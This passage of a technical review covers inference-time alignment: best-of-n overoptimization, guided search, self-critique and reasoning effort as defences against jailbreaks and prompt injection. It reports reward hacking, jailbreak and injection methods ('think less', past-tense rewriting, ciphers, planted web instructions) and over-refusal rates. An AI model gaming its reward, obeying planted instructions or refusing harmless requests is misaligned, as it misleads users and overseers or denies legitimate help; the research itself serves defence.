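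The reward error, ε², is the average squared difference between the score and the true reward over answers sampled from the reference model. In the medical example it is 0.004, because fabricated answers, which each have a squared error of 4, are rare.

Coverage, C, measures how hard the comparison model's answers are to find. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparison model to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the comparison model's answers. If the comparison model picks at random from the best sixteenth of the reference model's answers, C is 16. A small C means the reference model already gives good answers fairly often.

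No method can guarantee a regret below about a quarter of √(C × ε²). With C = 16 and a typical error ε of 0.01, that is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For best-of-n, if we leave out constants and logarithms, the guarantee is

regret ≤ C/n + √(n × ε²)

The term C/n shrinks because more draws make it more likely that the candidates include a good answer. The other term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as before, which can multiply the average squared error by n. With ε at 0.01, this term is 0.1 at n = 100 and reaches 1, the whole scale, at n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the regret does grow at this rate, so the growth is not just an artifact of a loose bound.

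Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case regret of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the limit for all methods shrinks in proportion to ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, again ignoring constants. The gap exists because raising n finds more good answers but also loosens the only restraint on how hard the software selects. However, a well-tuned best-of-n comes close to the limit for all methods if the comparison model makes no answer more than a modest number of times more likely than the reference model does.

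### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that gives the two jobs to separate settings: n for the number of draws and β for caution. For each prompt, the software takes these steps:

1. It draws n answers and scores them.
2. It finds the cut-off t at which the average of max(0, (score − t)/β) over the n answers is exactly 1.
3. It goes through a second batch of n answers one at a time. It rejects any that score below t and accepts each of the others with probability (score − t)/(highest possible score − t).
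4. It returns the first answer it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one further draw from the reference model.

Suppose four answers score 3, 2, 1 and 0, the highest possible score is 3, and β is 1. The cut-off is then 0.67, and the software accepts the four answers with probabilities of 100%, 57%, 14% and 0%. If all four are equally common, it returns them 58%, 33%, 8% and 0% of the time. Lowering β to 0.5 raises the cut-off to 1.5, and the software returns the top answer 75% of the time and the second-best 25%.

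An answer's chance of selection rises linearly with its score above the cut-off, rather than exponentially as in soft best-of-n. The algorithm can therefore increase an overrated answer's probability by at most a factor of roughly the highest possible score divided by β, however large n is. Drawing more answers brings the output closer to its target without making the selection favor high scores more strongly.

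With the right β, the algorithm's regret is within a constant factor of the limit for all methods. But the right β depends on C and ε, which a developer rarely knows, so β needs tuning too. The algorithm also needs more draws, on the order of 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.001, that is about 1,000 draws instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

The researchers tested it on mathematics and science questions with several small language models and four reward models. The table shows some of their results for Mistral-7B as percentage changes in accuracy compared with a single draw. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH is a harder set. The OpenAssistant reward model is small and weak, and ArmoRM is much better.

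| Test | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OpenAssistant | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| GSM8K | ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| MATH | OpenAssistant | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| MATH | ArmoRM | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With the weak reward model, best-of-n did worse than no selection, while the cautious algorithm did slightly better than no selection. With the strong reward model, the cautious algorithm gained less than best-of-n, although on MATH the difference was about the size of the standard error. The comparison also favours the cautious algorithm, because the researchers picked the best β for it but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed similarly. They suspect this is because each answer was either right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-n does well. A small trial on open-ended requests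 was too noisy to show which method was better.

So far, therefore, the algorithm's practical advantage is that it protects against setting n too high. The experiments also measured only whether answers to exam questions were correct, so they provide evidence about capability, not safe behaviour.

### Win rate or average reward

Sriraman and Block defend best-of-n using win rate, and Block is an author of both papers. They judge the reward model by its pairwise error, roughly how often it ranks two typical answers in the wrong order. The shortfall in win rate is then at most about n times this error, plus a term for good answers that n draws are unlikely to find.

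They use this bound to show that best-of-n is nearly optimal statistically. It is also computationally optimal, in that for some problems every method needs about as many draws. Both results require a well-chosen n. In the medical example, the win rate against a single draw peaks at 94% and falls to 36% at n = 1,024.

The conclusion changes under win rate because a lost comparison counts the same however bad the losing answer is. To show that best-of-n is suboptimal, Huang and colleagues used cases in which a few improbable answers have a large effect on average reward. Those answers barely change the win rate.

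Suppose that in the medical example, the invented study leads patients to take a dangerous dose, so a fabricated answer is worth −100 instead of 0. The order of the answers and every win rate stay the same, because the fabricated answer was already the worst.

| n | Win rate | Average reward if a fabrication is worth 0 | Average reward if it is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
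| 2 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 93% | 0.93 | −0.66 |
| 31 | 94% | 0.94 | −2.11 |

A developer would choose n = 31 based on win rate, but n = 2 based on average reward with the harm included.

Sriraman and Block also prove that when rewards have no upper limit, the shortfall in average reward can be arbitrarily large even as the pairwise error approaches zero, whatever method the developer uses. Rare, severe failures matter most for safety, so average reward is a better measure than pairwise error, and this result seems more important than the optimality theorem.

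Average reward is difficult to use because someone has to put a number on the harm. Huang and colleagues' guarantees also weaken as the range of possible rewards widens. Counting severe failures directly may be simpler. Because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, a failure that occurs in one draw in a million can make up at most one in 10,000 served answers at n = 100. This limit holds no matter how wrong the reward model is.

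### Softer selection and several scorers

The variant that Sriraman and Block propose limits the damage by returning a random answer from a fixed top-scoring fraction. If the software in the medical example picks from the top sixteenth of a very large batch, 1.6% of served answers are fabricated, the same as with best-of-16. Average true quality, again counting fabrications as 0, is 0.95, slightly above the best that plain best-of-n can do. The fraction still has to be chosen well, because if the software picked from the top thousandth, nearly every served answer would be a fabrication.

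Aminian and colleagues prove that soft best-of-n also has a limit on its KL divergence from the reference model, equal to the highest possible score divided by the temperature λ. With scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.5, the limit is 2 nats, which plain best-of-n passes at around 20 draws. This protection can, however, lower answer quality. In the medical example with λ = 0.5 and a very large n, fabrications make up 1.7% of served answers, but average quality is only 0.65 because the software often returns mediocre answers. Lowering λ to 0.25 raises the share of fabrications to 18%, because exponential weights strongly favour answers with inflated scores.

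Aminian and colleagues also offer a test closer to safety as evidence that softening helps most when the reward model is poor. They used a language model with 1 billion parameters, prompts from a dataset meant to expose safety vulnerabilities, and another language model as the judge. But the training data still limits how much softening can help. When Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with the exponential weighting that soft best-of-n approximates, the peak gain still grew with √(log M), and the fit was almost as close.

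Another defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models that each score every answer. The software can use the lowest score, so that an answer has to do well with all of them. How much this helps depends on whether the reward models make the same mistakes. Suppose the company adds four more reward models that judge honest answers correctly. If each of them overrates half of the fabricated answers, independently of the others, all five models overrate only one fabrication in 16. The best n rises from 31 to about 126, and average true quality at the peak rises from 0.94 to 0.98. If instead all four overrate the same half, the best n is only 44 and peak quality is 0.96. Shared mistakes are likely when the reward models learn from the same comparisons or start from the same pre-trained model.

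Aouad and colleagues cite work by two groups, led by Coste and by Eisenstein, which indicates that ensembles reduce overoptimization. According to the Eisenstein paper's title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", another name for overoptimization. An ensemble of five also requires five scoring runs for every candidate.

### Choosing n

A developer has to tune n using a better measure of quality than the scorer the software maximises. The scorer cannot show where quality peaks, because the average score of the selected answers keeps rising after their quality starts to fall. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. could find the peak only because they had a gold model. In practice, the better measure might be human raters, a larger reward model too slow to run on every request, or an exact check such as running a program's tests. The developer has to use it to judge answers to new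 prompts at several values of n, and to tune again when the reward model changes. The same applies to β in InferenceTimePessimism, the temperature in soft best-of-n and the top-scoring fraction.

Testers can find rare failures more easily by examining answers after selection, at the value of n the company plans to use. In the medical example, a tester would need about 3,000 single draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fabricated answer. About 100 answers selected at n = 31 would give the same chance, because selection makes the fabrications more common.

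An average over prompts can still mislead, because quality may already be falling on one kind of request while the overall curve is rising. Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins, especially for an individual prompt. Where a mistake could do serious harm, that uncertainty is a good reason to set n well below the apparent peak.

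## Search while the answer is being written

Best-of-n sampling scores answers only after the model has finished all of them. If one of sixteen drafts goes wrong in its first sentence, the model still writes the rest before the software discards the draft. Guided methods score partial answers, so they can drop or redirect such a draft early.

In one example from *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) drew 1,000 replies from Llama 3 8B and scored each one after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every reply that scored lower than the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have returned the same reply with about 85.5% fewer tokens.

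Nobody knows the winner's early score in advance, so speculative rejection uses a cruder rule. It starts many more replies than the processor's memory could hold if all of them were finished. Each time the memory is nearly full, it scores the unfinished replies and drops a fixed fraction of them, lowest scores first. Best-of-n needed 16 to 32 graphics processors to reach the reward that speculative rejection reached on one. Because the method imitates best-of-n with a very large n, it carries the same risk of overoptimization.

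### Scoring a partial answer

A natural score for an unfinished answer is its value, V, the average reward of the complete answers the reference model would write from that point. Suppose a reply to the weak business plan opens with "Your costs look too low". If a candid reply gets a reward of 1 and a flattering one gets 0, and the model would finish this reply candidly 90% of the time, the opening has a value of 0.9.

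Calculating this exactly would take a vast number of continuations, so developers train a model to predict it. A process reward model is trained to score partial answers, and in mathematics it usually scores a solution step by step. Some scorers assess whether the steps so far are correct, while *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) gives a partial answer the score of its best possible completion. Under the second definition, an opening that usually leads to a bad answer can still score highly if it could lead to a very good one.

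An ordinary reward model is poorly suited to scoring partial answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only on complete answers may give partial ones any score, because its training doesn't constrain those scores. It could score every partial answer zero and still rank complete answers perfectly. The researchers instead train the reward model on partial answers, treating the opening of a preferred answer as better than the opening of the rejected one. This is a rough assumption, since two answers can begin equally well.

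### Reweighting the next token

Guided methods usually aim at the same target as RLHF, the tilted distribution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Sampling from this directly is impractical because there are far too many possible answers to score. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, apply a similar formula to one token at a time:

1. The reference model computes the probability of each possible next token.
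2. A prefix scorer, trained to predict V, rates the answer as extended by each token.
3. The software multiplies each probability by exp(V/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.
4. It draws a token from the new probabilities, adds it to the answer and repeats.

Suppose the model begins its reply to the business plan with "Brilliant" 80% of the time and "Honestly" 20% of the time, and the scorer predicts final rewards of 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. With β at 0.25, the chance of "Honestly" rises to 73%.

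This procedure only approximates the tilted distribution over whole answers. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact factor as the average of exp(r/β) over the possible endings, rather than exp(V/β). Suppose one opening always earns 0.5 and another earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both have a value of 0.5, so controlled decoding treats them alike. The exact formula gives the uncertain opening nearly four times as much weight, on the assumption that the software will steer the later tokens too. With perfect scores, the uncertain opening would earn 1 98% of the time, but if the later scores were useless, it would earn 0 half the time.

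The main advantage of steering is that it can find good answers that best-of-n would almost never draw. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely, but doubling the probability of the right token at each of 20 positions makes the whole answer about a million times as likely. Steering can also raise the probability of an answer that the scorer overrates by just as much.

Mudgal and colleagues also tried a blockwise version, in which the model writes several continuations of, say, 32 tokens and the software keeps the best one before moving on. Users can start reading after the first block. When the reward was the length of the reply, six continuations per block did about as well as best-of-50. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, the blockwise version helped substantially but did not match best-of-n, and reweighting single tokens gave little improvement. Smaller blocks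 generally did worse.

The scorer may explain much of this. Given two complete answers, Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorers picked the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the full reward model. Usefully, the prefix scorer also worked on a different language model without retraining.

Some newer work changes how the guidance is set rather than how the search runs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calibrates the trade-off between reward and safety cost, then combines the two into a score that any decoding method can use. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* uses the reward model's gradient to choose tokens to insert at a few positions, so the result depends less on what the base model happens to sample.

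### Keeping and pruning several partial answers

Beam search keeps several partial answers, called the beam. In each round, the model writes several possible next steps for every answer in the beam, the scorer rates the extended answers, and the software keeps the highest-scoring few. With a beam of one, this is a greedy search. If each answer gets only one continuation, nothing is pruned until the end, and the method is the same as best-of-n.

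Monte Carlo tree search explores less evenly. It picks a promising branch, extends it, lets the model finish the answer from there, and uses the final score to update its estimate of every branch on the path. It relies on scores of complete answers, which tend to be more accurate than scores of partial ones, but the model writes a lot of text that the user never sees.

The evidence for beam search and Monte Carlo tree search is mixed even in mathematics. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared them with best-of-8 on 23 sets of problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model with its own process reward model. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy, the better beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated many more tokens. At least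 one of eight ordinary samples was correct 79.8% of the time, so the process reward model sometimes failed to select a correct answer that the language model had already written.

More search does not necessarily help. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that guided search beat repeated sampling when there were few samples but fell behind as the number of samples grew, by about 20% on the MATH benchmark at 32 samples.

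*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) traces the problem to partial answers that score high by chance. Suppose only one of 16 partial answers can still end correctly. Its true value is 1, the others' is 0, and the scorer adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The good answer gets the top score only about 26% of the time, compared with 76% if it had a single rival. If the software keeps the top four, the good answer survives about 61% of the time; otherwise it is pruned, and later scores can't bring it back.

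The proposed remedy is to keep a set of partial answers that score well but differ from one another. This improved guided search by 17–35% on average without retraining. The experiments were all in mathematics, so it is unknown whether diversity would help as much with safety.

### Drafting with a small model

Guided Speculative Inference saves compute by letting a small model write most of the text. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, describe the following procedure for each step of an answer:

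1. The small model drafts n possible next steps.
2. A process reward model scores each draft, and the large model computes how likely it would have been to write it.
3. The software corrects each score: corrected score = r + β × log(large model's probability / small model's probability).
4. It picks one draft at random, with probabilities in proportion to exp(corrected score/β).
5. If the corrected score of that draft reaches a threshold, the software keeps it. Otherwise the large model writes n steps of its own, and soft best-of-n picks one.

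The correction allows the small model's drafts to replace the large model's. Multiplying the small model's probability by exp(corrected score/β) cancels that probability and leaves the large model's probability times exp(r/β), which is the tilted distribution. Step 2 saves time because the large model can check all the tokens of a draft at once but has to write its own one at a time.

In the experiments, β was 0.05 and the threshold was 0.5. A draft that scores 0.7 but is 100 times less likely under the large model loses 0.23, which leaves it at 0.47, so the software rejects it. This test usually catches bad steps, but it sometimes rejects a correct step that the large model would have worded differently.

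Compared with running soft best-of-n on the large model alone, the method cut the time per problem by up to 28%. In one setting, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model drafting for a 14-billion-parameter one, it produced steps 51% faster, with a relative accuracy loss of about 3%. Geuter and colleagues also prove that the drafts approach the tilted distribution as n grows. But at β = 0.05, with scores between 0 and 1, their bound requires more than 10¹⁷ drafts per step to guarantee a KL divergence below 1 nat. The experiments used at most 256, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes from its measured results.

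Those results cover only mathematics and science questions. In principle, the correction could carry a large model's safety training over to a small model's drafts, since it lowers the score of a harmful step that the large model would rarely write, but this would need separate testing.

### Saffron-1: search built for safety

In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether search methods used for reasoning tasks could defend a model against a known jailbreak attack. They used Llama 3 8B to generate responses and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, to score them. At about 90 trillion FLOP per prompt, the attack succeeded roughly 50% of the time against best-of-n, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search.

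They blame what they call the exploration–efficiency dilemma. Best-of-n calls the scorer once per answer, whereas a tree search calls it for every candidate at every step. At about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, rating eight candidate tokens with a 1-billion-parameter scorer takes about as much compute as writing one token with an 8-billion-parameter model, even if the scorer never reprocesses the earlier text. When beam search explored four continuations of each partial answer instead of two, attack success fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, but compute rose from 122 to 320 trillion FLOP.

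Qiu and colleagues go further and argue that more exploration makes these methods less efficient. They measure efficiency as log(compute limit/compute used) divided by the attack success rate, so the result depends on the limit they chose, which was 500 trillion FLOP for beam search. With a limit of 5,000 trillion, exploring four continuations would be slightly more efficient than exploring two by this measure. The comparison with best-of-n at equal compute doesn't depend on the limit, so it is the stronger evidence.

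They also suggest that search does worse on safety because open-ended requests have no fixed answer to vote on. That may be part of the reason, but Cinquin and colleagues found no clear advantage for search in mathematics either. Unreliable scores for partial answers could explain both results.

Saffron-1 replaces the usual scorer with a multifurcation reward model, which rates every possible next token in a single call. For each partial answer in the beam, the software looks up the scores of the tokens that are plausible under the language model. It then keeps the highest-scoring extensions across the whole beam. With eight partial answers and 20 plausible tokens each, an ordinary scorer would need 160 calls per round, while this one needs eight. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) had already contrasted scorers that rate all candidates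 in one pass with those that need a pass for each.

To train the scorer, the researchers ran Llama Guard on the openings of conversations from a public dataset, which produced 4 million token-level scores. The scorer learned to predict the score of each opening from the text before its last token. It got feedback only on tokens that actually came next, which takes much less compute than scoring every alternative. Most of its predictions were within 1 point of Llama Guard's scores, on a scale from about −10 to +10. Its scores are unreliable for tokens that never appeared in the training data, so the software blocks those tokens. The software also processes shared openings once and reuses the stored computation for each branch.

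In the main experiment, every method used about as much compute as best-of-32 and was tested on two sets of harmful prompts. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-n | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 needed about 60 trillion FLOP to bring the attack success rate down to around 40%, while the best alternative needed about 190 trillion. Attack success kept falling as the beam widened, from 82.7% with one partial answer to 33.6% with 64. Since the attack still worked a third of the time, this is a useful layer of defence but far from a complete one.

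The paper does not measure how often Saffron-1 refuses harmless requests. A scorer works only with language models that split text into the same tokens as it does. The defence protects only models accessed through a company's service, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the search.

### A good opening and a bad ending

All of these methods depend on scoring unfinished answers, and an answer can change direction after it is scored. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between a partial solution's score and the correctness of its final answer was about 0.5 near the end but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. The Saffron-1 experiments could hardly have shown whether this problem affects safety, because they stopped each answer after at most 32 new tokens, or about two sentences.

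A scorer's timing matters as well as its accuracy. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the scorer is perfect but one token late: its score reflects each token only after the model has written the next one. Every candidate for the next token then gets the same score, so the steered model behaves exactly like the unsteered one. A safety scorer that detects a harmful instruction only after the model has written it has much the same defect.

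They let the software delete tokens. At each step it either adds a token or removes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the scores, so it can still undo a mistake that the scores reveal late. They prove that this stops errors from building up over a long answer, provided that the scores are never off by more than a fixed factor and the final reward is exact. The number of steps needed for this guarantee grows at least with the square of the answer's length. They tested the method on small tasks such as balancing brackets.

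A more recent experiment shows that an answer can open safely and still become harmful. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) steers a model whose safety training is weak by averaging its next-token probabilities with those of a small, well-aligned model. It does this only for the first few tokens of three parallel answers. The original model then finishes all three, and a judge model picks the safest. Steering six tokens was enough for four of the five models tested. The fifth, a mathematics model, began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway, so it needed 20.

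Across the five models, refusals of AdvBench's harmful requests rose from 38.1% to 91.5%, at about five times the usual running cost. The refusal count relied on matching standard phrases, so it could include answers that refused and then complied, but the benchmark's own judge also rated 97.2% of the answers as safe. On WildJailbreak, which has longer and more elaborate attacks, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, to 21.0%.

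For Llama 3.1 8B, Chawla and colleagues compared the method with simpler defences:

| Defence | AdvBench requests refused | HarmBench requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| Fixed opening for every answer | 97.7% | 82.0% | 23.7% |
| AlignBeam | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard filter on the finished answer | 99.4% | 98.2% | 34.6% |

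The harmless requests come from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of requests designed to look suspicious. A fixed opening did about as well as AlignBeam with less than half the compute, so most of the benefit seems to come from starting the answer safely rather than from searching. The filter stopped more harmful answers than any other method, probably in part because it could check each answer in full, but it also blocked more harmless requests than any other method.

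A developer can combine guided search with a check on the complete answer, which requires only one more call to a scorer. But the user then has to wait for the whole answer, and can't start reading early as blockwise decoding would otherwise allow.

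## Self-critique, revision and longer reasoning

Best-of-n sampling and guided search use extra computation to generate alternatives and select among them with a scorer. Sequential methods use it to revise or reason about a single answer. They usually have no separate scorer, so the result depends on how well the model evaluates its own work.

### Draft, critique, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop a simple form that later work often takes as its starting point. One language model does everything, with three prompts and no extra training:

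1. The model writes a first draft, y₀, in response to the request x.
2. A second prompt asks it for feedback, f₀, on the draft. The prompt includes examples of feedback that points to a particular fault and suggests a particular remedy.
3. A third prompt asks it to rewrite the draft using the feedback.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until the feedback signals that no more changes are necessary, or until it reaches a limit. It then returns the latest version.

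In each round the model M reads all the earlier drafts and feedback, which helps it avoid repeating a mistake:

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, y₁, f₁, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The experiments allowed up to four rounds, which take nine calls to the model. Across seven tasks and three models, the loop improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

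| Task | First draft | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies (share of comparisons won) | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Sentences that must include 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making programs faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics | 92.9% | 93.1% |

Revision works better when the feedback is specific. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a text to express the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. So if the model has called the weak business plan brilliant, "the reply never mentions that costs exceed revenue" is likely to help more than "be more honest".

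The loop worked well where faults are easy to see, such as a missing concept. In mathematics, a wrong solution can look coherent, and ChatGPT responded to 94% of the solutions that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose to more than 5%.

### Why a model can make its answer worse

Revision can spoil a good answer as well as repair a bad one. Suppose a share a of first answers are right, and that revision repairs a wrong answer with probability g and spoils a right one with probability h. Then

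accuracy after revision = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g

Accuracy after revision is higher than a only if g/h is greater than a/(1 − a). To improve by revising, a model that is right 95.5% of the time has to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, compared two versions of a self-correction loop. In one, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer. In the other, the researchers used the correct labels to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right. Their benchmarks included CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

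| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, no outside help | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

With labels, h is zero, so accuracy cannot fall. GPT-4 repaired 44% of its wrong answers on GSM8K this way. If it repaired the same share without labels, the drop in accuracy to 89.0% means it spoiled about 9% of its right answers. Some earlier studies that reported large gains had used the labels, which a deployed system does not have.

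Two other comparisons count against the revision loop. On the task with required concepts, a single call with fuller instructions in the first prompt scored 81.8%, and revision then lowered this to 75.1%. On GSM8K, several copies of a model criticising one another's answers scored 83.0% after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. A fair test of revision should therefore start from a good first prompt and give the baseline the same amount of compute.

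*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues instead that self-correction works if the temperature is zero and the prompt does not suggest that the answer is wrong. But Huang and colleagues had tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero, with a prompt saying the answer could be correct or incorrect, and accuracy still fell. The 2024 experiments covered four models and had no error bars, so the evidence for a general ability is fairly weak.

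Part of the difficulty seems to come from whether the text is presented as the model's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presents identical errors either as the model's own output or as outside text. Models often corrected the error in outside text but missed it in their own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and proposes that the model review its draft in a fresh session, where the draft looks like someone else's. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error also prompted some corrections, so the models were able to correct some errors they had otherwise missed.

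Outside feedback can also come from running a program's tests, looking up a source or asking a different model. For safety, the feedback might be a classifier's verdict that the draft breaks a rule. The condition on g/h applies here too, but harmful answers and needless refusals are not equally bad. If 99% of drafts are acceptable, revision has to repair bad drafts at 99 times the rate at which it spoils good ones to avoid making more mistakes overall. If a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, a ratio of about 2 is enough. Revision can therefore be worthwhile for safety even when it increases the total number of mistakes.

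### Reasoning over a written policy

A critic also needs a standard to judge against. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about that text before answering. The developers take these steps:

1. They train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt and have the model reason about safety-related requests. A reward model that can read the policy filters the results.
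3. They remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns both the policy and how to apply it.
4. They use reinforcement learning, with the same reward model, to make the reasoning more effective.

In ordinary RLHF, and in methods where an AI applies written principles to label training examples, the model trains on the labels but not on the rules behind them. Self-Refine adds reasoning at inference time, but it follows a fixed sequence of prompts and has no learned policy to apply. Deliberative alignment trains the policy into the model's weights, and the model then uses tokens at inference time to apply it to each request.

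In one example, a user disguised a request with a simple cipher, asking for help evading the police and telling the model not to show the decoded text. OpenAI's o1 decoded the request in its reasoning, recognised the trick, found the relevant rule and refused. On OpenAI's benchmarks, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But the two models differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from reasoning at inference time. Varying the amount of reasoning within one model is a better test.

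### Reasoning effort as a safety setting

Most developers now let customers choose how much a model reasons. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models take an effort level from none to max, Claude takes one from low to max, and Gemini has a similar "thinking level". Customers pay for the reasoning tokens and wait while the model writes them, so they have a strong incentive to choose a low setting. At medium effort, for instance, Claude Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on a software benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens.

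Someone who lowers a model's reasoning effort to save money may also change how often it refuses harmful requests or follows malicious instructions. The names of effort levels are only a rough guide, because "medium" at one company may mean far more reasoning than "medium" at another.

Researchers can control the length of reasoning more directly in open models with a technique called budget forcing. If the model reaches a token limit, the software ends the reasoning and prompts the model for its final answer. If the model begins to end its reasoning early, the software adds the word "Wait" so that the model continues.

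### More reasoning against attacks

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect. They varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources, such as the length of the hostile text or the number of attempts.

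In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply the right answer by seven. Other tests used altered images, requests for harmful information, and web pages with planted instructions.

| Test | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|
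| Mathematics with hostile text | Attack success tended towards zero in many cases |
| Web pages with planted instructions | Attack success fell to zero in most settings |
| A collection of known jailbreaks | Safety scores for the worst tenth of responses rose almost steadily |
| Harmful requests rewritten by an attacking model | Little evidence of improvement |
| Altered images | Accuracy improved, but many attacks still worked |

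When the attacker asked for seven times the right answer, the attack's success rate rose at first as the model reasoned more, then fell. With very little reasoning, the attack often failed, apparently because the model could not follow the attacker's pattern.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get the model to break a rule at the lowest level and about 16 at the middle three. They still succeeded at the highest level, but needed an average of 22.6 attempts. When the researchers reused prompts that had worked at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Most of that drop had occurred by the third level, where 21% worked.

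The main exception was requests where the policy itself was ambiguous. An attacking model could remove the signs of bad intent from a harmful request, leaving a question with legitimate uses. The model under attack answered it, and the grader compared the answer with the original request and counted the attack as successful. Similarly, one method had a success rate below 5% on ordinary harmful requests but up to 25% when the researchers put them in the past tense.

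Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policy, rather than to a lack of robustness. Their explanation is reasonable, since some of the answers broke no rule, but the attacker may still get useful information. Thinking longer about a policy also does not close its loopholes. The researchers say a safe model must separate instructions from data, have a policy, know that policy, and apply it to unfamiliar cases, but their results concern only the last of these requirements.

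Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. In a "think less" attack, the prompt persuades the model to reason only briefly. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and a company can monitor for it by flagging unusually short reasoning. In "nerd sniping", the opposite problem, a model gets stuck in a long and unproductive line of thought. At all but the lowest effort level, attacks succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was among the longest 5% than when it was of median length. This does not prove that the extra length caused the failures, because a confusing attack could cause both the long reasoning and the failure.

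### When attackers can see the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing to vary the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When they judged only the final answers, the results broadly agreed with those for o1:

- QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest.
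- The same model protected a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 80% with the longest.
- Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B stayed at around 70%.

The prompts in the first two tests gave explicit defensive instructions, so the model had a clear rule to apply. Harmful requests are more ambiguous, which may be why extra reasoning did not help there.

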